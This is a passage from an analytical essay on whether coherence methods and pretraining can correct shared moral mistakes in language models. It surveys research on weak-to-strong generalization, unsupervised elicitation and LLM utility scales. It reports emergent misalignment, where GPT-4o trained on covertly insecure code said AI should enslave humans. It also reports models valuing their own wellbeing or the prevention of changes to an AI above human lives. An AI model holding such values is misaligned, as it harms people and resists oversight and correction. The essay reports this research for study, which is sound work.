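In an image-recognition version of the experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and the ceiling was 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42 percent, while a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have recovered none.

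Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results were mixed on chess puzzles, and students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers then changed the training to reward a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

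Burns and colleagues think the student can correct faulty labels because it has already learned a great deal about the questions from text, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. The student's earlier knowledge plays much the same role as background theories in wide reflective equilibrium.

Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions about justice, duty, virtue and utility. The researchers' charts identify datasets by number instead of name, so readers can't tell which results are for ETHICS. The correct answers in ETHICS are also human judgments, so a student that beat its supervisor there would have become better at matching those judgments, which is an improvement only where the judgments are right.

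### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained for long enough on unlimited faulty labels would copy every mistake. The actual students moved in that direction. On the language datasets, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

The kind of mistake mattered as much as the number. In one experiment with science questions, the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on its accuracy. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

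Another experiment made imitation trivial by adding to each question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer. Average recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Even with the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80 percent to 5 percent.

When the supervisor's mistakes were systematic, the student could learn to answer as the supervisor would, which fits the labels better than the truth does. Scattered mistakes had no pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human mistakes easy to copy. Moral mistakes that most writers share should be among the easiest to copy, because they will appear so often in the training data.

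Later researchers have confirmed the basic effect without making it reliable. EleutherAI found it on 21 language datasets with open models, but most of its changes to the training did not help. Ye et al., in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2025), found it in those three areas, which are closer to ethics. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the student's limits mainly to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate and recognize when it might be wrong, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. People working on the problem by hand have also made slow progress. Two researchers at Anthropic spent a week improving four of the most promising methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between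 two small models.

### Labels that predict one another

A pretrained model may be able to do without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

score = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions).

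The researchers measure the first part by showing the model every labelled example but one and recording the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing label. They do this for each label and add up the results. The number α sets how much this total counts compared with contradictions. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

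Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four ways to label them. In two of these, the more harmless options are honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, so the labels predict one another badly. In the other two, they are honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating.

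Both of these sets follow a single pattern, as do Tobias's theology and its reversed version. Coherence narrows the four options to these two, and the method favors honesty only because the model learned from text during pretraining how people use the word "harmless".

The search resembles reflective equilibrium without explicit principles:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
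2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but does so less and less often.

With the researchers' settings, the search has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 2 percent chance after a thousand steps. Accepting some of these changes helps the search escape dead ends, such as the one Anna reached in the simulations, where she could improve her position only by dropping a principle and a judgment together.

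The researchers trained models on the labels they found and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with the method's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or is it a common misconception? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
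| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | One person's judgment on each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The second row is the most encouraging result about shared errors. Pretraining text contains many common misconceptions, yet the method usually labelled them as false. But the same text contains encyclopedias and articles that correct them, and it may have included the test itself. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the Llama models they used had been trained on the test, though they give other evidence that such leaks don't explain their results.

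The third row is closest to ethics, but the answers counted as correct were the majority view of four people. The result therefore shows that the method's labels were better than one person's for teaching a model what a group would say. We would expect this if the method removed scattered mistakes by individuals. If all four people shared a moral mistake, a model that repeated it would be scored as correct, so the result can't show whether the method corrects shared mistakes.

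### How much the starting labels matter

In one test, Wen and colleagues started the search with a few labels, all of them wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct these labels as it added others. It did worse in preliminary experiments that started with a label for every example, whether the labels were random or the model's own first answers, and it often got stuck with a poor result. People who seek reflective equilibrium usually start in a similar position, because they already have opinions about most of the cases they consider.

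Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as their method's but had its mistakes in random places. Models learned less from it. The researchers suspect that their method's labels work better because they match the model's understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining mistakes also match that understanding, and more searching for coherence is unlikely to remove them.

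Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat the method. The model had to pick which of two poems a person would prefer, without being told that the person prefers poems containing the word "sun". It did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already "salient" to the model, meaning prominent in what it learned from text. A moral truth that hardly any writer had noticed would probably not be salient either.

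They still think the method can help train general assistants. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet using those labels. It scored about as well overall as a version trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on conversation and safety and worse on maths and coding. However, another Anthropic model did the scoring, so this too measures agreement with a standard the developers already had.

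### Patterns as consistent as the truth

An earlier method relied on consistency alone. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a probability. The probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. The training therefore minimises

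[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The idea was that few features of a text other than its truth would satisfy this. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that any yes-or-no feature can, which is a form of the isolation objection. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms are then zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

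The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They took film reviews, which a probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. In another experiment, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the probes matched her wrong answers.

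Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, the probes may only have detected whether two words in the text matched. But the researchers predict that better methods will face the same problem, because a model that predicts text well needs to represent what many different people believe. It will have features for the views of political parties, religions and cultures, and each set of views may be about as consistent as the truth.

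Wen and colleagues intended mutual predictability to solve this problem. It should exclude a feature like the number of words, which is hard for a model to recognise from a few labelled examples, but it is less likely to exclude a feature that the model recognises easily.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by adding features other than truth that the methods could pick up on. They did not run internal coherence maximization, but they included a related method that has similar accuracy and needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. In a set of maths problems, they added a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually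 reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers think the character's opinion did more damage because it was more salient.

They also used statements by politicians and other public figures that a fact-checking website had rated. Whether a statement was true was unrelated to whether it leaned left or right. When the researchers asked for the true statements, nearly every method, including the relabelling one, sorted them by political leaning instead. But on a different dataset, about rude comments, the relabelling method was the only one to resist a distracting feature. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably.

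Another of their tests bears directly on moral judgments, because it mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen, some typically liberal and others typically conservative. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the politics, so almost all of the variation in its scores should come from the maths. For every method that worked without correct labels for these questions, the maths contributed less than 60 percent of the variation, where 50 percent would mean equal contributions. Canavan and colleagues treat the political claims as having no definite answer. A moral realist may disagree, but should still worry about a method that scores contested political claims almost as confidently as maths solutions.

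The experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning step by step. A stronger model that reasoned at length might detect that it was sorting by party, but greater consistency alone would not give it a reason to sort by truth instead.

### The most probable set of answers

Qiu and colleagues call their more general theory coherence optimization. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together. The model assesses the answers one at a time, each in the light of those before it:

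coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given 1 and 2) + …

Internal coherence maximization is closely related, since it assesses each answer in light of all the others. Debate is a special case with two questions, in which each side keeps revising its argument in response to the other's.

A small example involves sauces. Suppose we want to predict what someone puts on burgers and fries, and a model gives the combinations these probabilities:

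| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 35 percent and mayonnaise 30 percent. For fries alone, ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise by the same margin. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 17.5 percent, while mayonnaise on both has 30 percent. The most coherent set of answers therefore contains the less probable answer to each question.

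Maximizing coherence gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but not the most correct answers on average. Someone who guesses mustard and ketchup will get an average of 0.7 answers right out of two, while someone who guesses mayonnaise twice will get 0.6. Anna faced the same trade-off when she accepted the most probable moral theory and, with it, a duty she thought she probably didn't have. Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly, so maximizing coherence slightly lowers expected accuracy in their own example.

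### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about a method that also uses some correct labels. The method looks for answers that match those labels, and penalises sets of answers that are improbable according to a prior. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that holds with high probability. This minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produces the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available.

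A related result guarantees a minimum accuracy that depends heavily on the prior probability the model assigns to the full set of correct answers. Suppose we have 1,000 correct labels and accept a 5 percent risk that the guarantee fails. If that probability is 1 in 2⁵⁰, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 54 percent. If it is 1 in 2²⁵⁰, the minimum falls below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing.

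Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than its rivals on ordinary problems, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties. They also note that the theorem covers only very unlucky outcomes and assumes some correct labels, whereas in practice people often maximize coherence without any. They conjecture that maximizing coherence without labels works about as well under certain conditions, because the pretrained model has already learned from its training text, but they offer only an informal argument.

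### Gains and over-optimization

They tested the idea on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters and easy maths problems. In each run, the model answered 100 problems and then revised its answers for 40 rounds. Each round kept a random quarter of the current answers as examples and drew new answers to the other problems. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9 percent to 35.6 percent. When each round kept 85 percent of the answers, accuracy rose only to 27.7 percent.

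The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying those rounds requires knowing the answers, and some of the peaks were probably luck. The gain from 24.9 to 35.6 percent is real, and accuracy also rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent on separate problems that played no part in the revisions. The model's developer reports 44.4 percent on this test under somewhat different conditions, so the gain seems to come from better use of abilities the model already had.

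In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters found the misleading solutions more probable when it assessed each one separately. But when it compared solutions to related problems, the honest ones supported one another more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that whoever writes a misleading solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, so the solution fits badly with other work on the topic. This is good evidence that coherence can reveal some lies. It may not reveal an honest mistake that runs through all the related work, because people who make such a mistake aren't trying to avoid the truth.

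The choice of prior, the model used to measure coherence, also mattered. The researchers measured how coherent chatbots' answers to research questions were, and checked whether the more coherent chatbots had better public ratings. As the models used as priors got larger, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for pretrained models and least for models trained to please users. This suggests that training a model to please users makes its coherence measurements a worse guide to truth. But the ratings come from people voting for the answers they prefer, so they are a rough measure of truth at best.

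Too much optimization can be harmful. In early runs, the small Llama model sometimes kept giving narrow, repetitive answers. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state, before it was given any of its own revisions. After many rounds, some texts also began to sound unnatural to human readers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the oddest result when it answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest. Still, it shows that the larger group of answers doesn't always prevail. The researchers advise stopping when accuracy or readability starts to fall, which is hard to do in ethics because nobody can measure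 moral accuracy directly.

### Whether pretraining can ground moral answers

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method will settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and most conspiracy theories contradict so much of it that the model assigns them a low probability from the start. Stronger reasoning should help further by revealing subtler contradictions. But they add that the method may still settle on a coherent falsehood unless the model assigns a higher probability to the complete set of true answers than to a typical set of its own answers.

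This is a good reply for mathematics and many ordinary facts. People who get a sum wrong usually give different answers, while those who get it right agree. People who write about photosynthesis have also had to take account of experiments. The text a model learns from therefore contains the results of a great deal of contact with the world, which Tobias's theology lacked.

Moral text has less of this contact. The theorem measures accuracy against whatever distribution produces the correct answers. If that distribution is what people write about ethics, a pretrained model approximates it very well, but "accuracy" then means agreement with people, including their shared mistakes. If the distribution is instead the moral truth, accuracy means what we want, but we have no proof that a pretrained model is close to it. A moral realist needs the second interpretation, but the argument for using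 pretrained models supports only the first.

Qiu and colleagues cite the defence of slavery as a false ideology that incoherence exposed. They describe the idea of universal human rights as a new observation that conflicted with that defence. But universal human rights is a moral idea rather than an observation, and people can reject it. Fitzhugh knew the principle of equal rights well and restored coherence by giving it up.

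Coherence could still have corrected the majority in some slaveholding societies. Suppose a model learns from the writings of a society in which 70 percent of writers defend slavery. We ask the model what justifies slavery and what masters owe their slaves. The opponents all answer "nothing" and "freedom". Half of the defenders cite scripture and half cite nature. In each group, half say that masters owe kindness and half say that they owe only food and shelter. As with the sauces, the opponents' pair of answers has a probability of 30 percent, and each of the defenders' four pairs has 17.5 percent. So the most coherent answers condemn slavery, even though most of the text defends it.

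This works for the same reason as in Huemer's robbery example, and only because the defenders of slavery are divided. The method favours the largest group of writers who agree in detail, whatever they agree on. If Fitzhugh had converted all the defenders to one doctrine, that doctrine would have had a probability of 70 percent. In a society where a united 30 percent defended slavery while its opponents disagreed about why it was wrong, the method would also have endorsed slavery. The wording of the questions matters too, because if we had asked only whether slavery is right, "yes" would have won by 70 to 30.

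Pretraining can better ground the factual claims behind a moral view. Newspapers that defended slavery also printed advertisements for runaways, and a model trained on thousands of them would have evidence against the claim that slaves were contented. It could then detect a conflict that Fitzhugh missed. But to condemn slavery, it would still need a moral principle, which would have to come from the same text.

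Researchers could test some of this with existing methods. In one copy of the ETHICS dataset, they could reverse every label on one theme, such as duties to distant strangers, and in another copy reverse the same number of labels at random. The results of Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model would correct the random changes more easily. But today's models have already read many arguments on both sides of such questions, so this would show only whether pretraining can outweigh bad labels. Researchers would have to repeat the test on a model trained only on old texts to find out what happens when the pretraining data contains the mistake.

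## Language models whose values grow more consistent

Language models' choices between outcomes become more coherent as developers make the models larger and more capable, even when developers don't specifically search for coherence. If coherence alone corrected moral mistakes, these models' values should improve too.

A model's choices can be consistent with each other but conflict with the principles it states. Suppose a model always chooses to save one Japanese person rather than five Americans, and none of its other choices conflict with this. If it also states that all human lives count equally, it could remove the conflict by giving up that principle, as Fitzhugh did. To correct the mistake, it would have to change its choices, and it would have a reason to do so if it recognised that nationality has no bearing on whom to save. Most experiments measure only whether a model's choices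 are consistent with each other, because that is easiest to test.

### How researchers turn choices into a scale of value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed each of 23 language models many pairs of these and asked which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models sometimes keep choosing the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

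The researchers then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers until the following formula matched the model's choices as well as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

The function Φ turns the difference into a probability. It gives 50 percent at 0, 84 percent at 1 and 98 percent at 2. If the fall in poverty has a utility of 1.5, the kayak has −0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty 98 percent of the time.

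Such a scale fits well only if the model's choices are consistent. If a model preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no three numbers could reproduce its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested each scale on pairs they had not used to build it. They report that GPT-4o's scale predicted 92.0 percent of its choices, while a scale built from random answers predicted 50.3 percent. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a standard exam of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the kayak example.

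### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To find out how models weigh lives, the researchers described different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3. Saving ten Americans has about the same utility, since ln(10) is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate in GPT-4o. They also found that it traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

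These weights don't make GPT-4o's choices any less consistent. If b were 0 for both countries, the lives would count equally and the scale would be just as coherent, much as Tobias's theology was no more coherent than the version with summer and winter swapped. A test for cycles can't distinguish the two scales. Mazeika and colleagues showed that consistency grew with model size, but not whether the weights on lives became more or less equal, so their results give no evidence that growing consistency corrected the weights.

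When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny that it values one country's people above another's. If so, its stated principle conflicts with its choices, which is the kind of conflict that reflective equilibrium is supposed to resolve. The experiment didn't show GPT-4o its own choices and ask it to reconsider, so we don't know whether it would have given up the principle or the choices.

The researchers did change a model's choices from outside, by training a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another model played the assembly's members, using profiles drawn from the US census. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on new questions. The correction is only as good as the assembly's votes, and training on a worse assembly's votes would presumably have changed the model's choices too.

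Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank these futures along with the other outcomes. More capable models tended to rank a reversal lower the stronger the preference it would overturn. This need not conflict with a method that keeps every judgment open to revision. Anyone who is convinced that torture is wrong would also rather not come to think otherwise, but may still listen to arguments. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

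### Whether the scale belongs to the model or to the question

Critics doubt that these scales describe anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives but added indifference as a possible answer. GPT-4o's answers then gave lives equal value across nationalities.

Mazeika and colleagues had considered indifference. They argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter every time, so averaging over both orders of the options gives an even split. If GPT-4o had been merely indifferent, the forced choices should have shown equal weights. Perhaps GPT-4o has a real but weak leaning, which it sets aside whenever it has an acceptable way not to choose. The neutral answer would then follow its principle of equality, while the forced answers would show what it does when it has to choose. Both kinds of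 answer matter, because a model that helps to allocate scarce medicine can't always answer that it has no preference.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions about social values and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the answer choices or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's scale hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them after pages of computer code.

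Those checks all kept the model's task the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The study used 50 outcomes and let the models reason briefly before choosing. The broad order of the outcomes changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two settings. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. The last column below shows the largest exchange rate in any setting divided by the smallest, for the typical pair of outcomes.

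| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed between settings | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one person's death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

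Sonnet is the most capable model in the table and the most sensitive to its task, while the smallest Llama is the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models may become more consistent within each setting and less consistent across settings. Some of the inconsistency across settings may be reasonable, because a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what its user wants to say. Trhlik and colleagues could not distinguish such predictions from a change in the model's own values. Length also seems to matter, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones.

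A stable scale might still have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The scales again predicted new choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the texts written for outcomes the model ranked highly over those written for low-ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because simply urging them to try hard produced the preferred text 76.8 percent of the time.

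Values did affect the quality of the writing in one case. When the prize was plainly harmful, judges preferred the texts to ones written for no stated cause only 40.5 percent of the time. Developers train models to avoid obvious harm, so this may reflect a trained rule more than a finely graded utility scale. GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate is therefore weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person in practice, though it is still good evidence that a large set of choices can be both orderly and morally arbitrary.

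### Training a model to give firmer moral verdicts

Another way to measure moral consistency is to ask for a verdict, change something that shouldn't matter, and ask again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) did this with everyday conflicts, collecting 129,156 judgments from four models. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story's point of view changed, so testing only superficial changes would have made those judgments look stable.

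In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to reduce this kind of instability through training, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded it for writing the ones it judged best.

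They also tried showing the untrained model four worked examples before each question, which takes fewer resources than training it. The table gives the results of both approaches.

| | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
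| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved the flips but improved nothing else by much. The model still told both sides of a quarrel that they were right, almost as often as before, and it became slightly worse at interpreting fables. Its style changed more than its judgment. It used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of the text, so the model may have learned to sound decisive.

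De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency and good judgment are separate, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the training removed one kind of inconsistency and left another in place. A model that sides with each party in turn is inconsistent too, since both can't be right about the same quarrel, so the second row measures a more demanding kind of consistency. Only the fables had correct answers, and matching a fable to its moral is partly a test of reading. Still, nothing in the results suggests that firmer verdicts were more often correct.

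The training made the model more consistent about what to do but less consistent about which arguments were good. In a separate test with 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the trained model reached no stable preference in 47.3 percent of pairs, up from 33.5 percent before training. Reflective equilibrium needs both kinds of consistency, because a person who can't tell a good argument from a bad one has no sound way to decide which judgment to revise.

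### How a narrow fault in training can spread

Training can also carry a fault from one kind of case to many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

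One explanation is that the model inferred a character from the examples. In the text it learned from, people who secretly sabotage a colleague's work probably behave badly in other ways too, so the simplest way to imitate such a person is to become generally malicious. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters. The model's answers got worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it.

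A related explanation is that general malice is easier to learn than a fault confined to code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one such experiment to look for a narrower solution, but found no convincing case of a model that fitted the bad examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The model's internal activity before the narrow training also partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly, which suggests that what it had already learned shaped how the fault spread.

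The same tendency to fit examples to a familiar pattern helped the student models that learned from a weaker model's scattered mistakes. But if every example is bad in the same way, that pattern may be a bad character, and the model extends the fault to questions the examples didn't cover. Clara also extended a fault to new cases, but she did so by reasoning her way to a principle, whereas training changed GPT-4o directly. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, so its answers did not reflect a consistently evil outlook.

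When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but almost never gave hostile answers to other questions. The request gave an innocent reason for the flaws, so they were no longer evidence about the assistant's character. How a model generalises from an example therefore depends on the apparent reason for the act as well as the act itself.

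Developers can also undo the damage with little training data. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging for developers who can recognise the fault and supply better data, but the model did not correct itself. The repair was probably easy because earlier training had already produced good behaviour that could be restored. If nearly all of a model's training text shared a moral mistake, there might be no better behaviour for a few hundred examples to restore.

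### Whether longer reasoning changes a first opinion

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to revise their first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they use it. Its measure relies on a rule from probability theory. A rational person who can predict that an hour's thought will make them more confident should be more confident already. So nobody should be able to predict from a first opinion alone which way a rational person will change their mind.

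The researchers had GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and estimate how strongly it expressed a belief, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line through many such changes:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be 0 for a rational reasoner. If it is positive, views that start high tend to rise relative to views that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. Suppose M is 0.1 at every step, and a model begins with a belief of 0.8 in one claim and 0.3 in another. After five steps, the gap between the two beliefs grows from 0.5 to about 0.8, whatever the merits of the claims.

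He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Some questions asked for forecasts of real events. Others came from a Reddit forum where people post opinions, many of them about values, and invite others to change their minds. The models received either no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, or an instruction to stick to their first view. Averaging the six models' scores for step-by-step reasoning gives these results:

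| Instruction | Forecasts | Value-laden questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| Think critically | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| Stick to the first view | 0.062 | 0.112 |

Under every instruction, every model had a positive score on value-laden questions, and it was always higher than the model's score on forecasts. Asking models to think critically cut the average score on forecasts by about 40 percent but hardly changed the score on values, so it did little to stop their reasoning from reinforcing their moral opinions.

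Debate between two copies of a model worked better for forecasts, where no score differed clearly from zero. On value-laden questions, 17 of the 18 debate scores were still positive, although only four were statistically significant. Copies of a model share its biases, so they may be poor critics of each other's values.

Entrenchment also went with lower accuracy on forecasts. When the score was near 0, the models' forecasts were slightly better than answering 50 percent every time, and when it was about 0.04 they were worse. He and colleagues suggest that similar or higher scores on values also indicate poor judgment. That inference is plausible, but the score can mislead. Suppose a model first assigns a probability of 0.7 to a set of claims of which 90 percent are true, and 0.3 to a set of which 10 percent are true. Reasoning then moves these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 1,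 far higher than any in the study, yet the average squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09 because the model was too cautious at first. Nobody can check whether this has happened with moral opinions, as forecasters can once the outcomes are known.

A score of 0 isn't proof of open-mindedness either. Martin, who never changes his mind about random killing, would score 0 because all his changes are 0, and so would someone who changed their mind at random. The score can show a lopsided pattern across many questions, but not whether any one revision responded to a good reason.

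To measure that, researchers would have to vary the reasons they give a model. They could assign it a moral opinion to defend, show it either a strong objection or an equally fluent bad one, and check whether only the strong objection changed its opinion. People would have to agree beforehand on which objections were strong, which is easiest when an objection corrects a fact or exposes a contradiction. He and colleagues studied only reasoning without new evidence, and did not systematically test models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Those models may revise their opinions more readily, or just defend them at greater length.

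## Proposals to have AI reflect beyond human moral views

In the tests by He and colleagues, reasoning tended to reinforce models' moral opinions. Some philosophers and AI researchers still hope that future systems will reflect well enough to notice moral mistakes that people have missed. Their proposals differ in whose views the AI would start from and what could lead it to revise them.

### Predicting what people would think on reflection

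One idea is to have an AI work out what people would want if they had reflected further, and be guided by that instead of what they want now. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named an early form of this idea coherent extrapolated volition. Anna's case shows the appeal. If an AI simply adopted her present views, it would agree that she owes nothing to a distant child. If it predicted her views after she had learned how distance affects sympathy, it might conclude that she does owe the child something.

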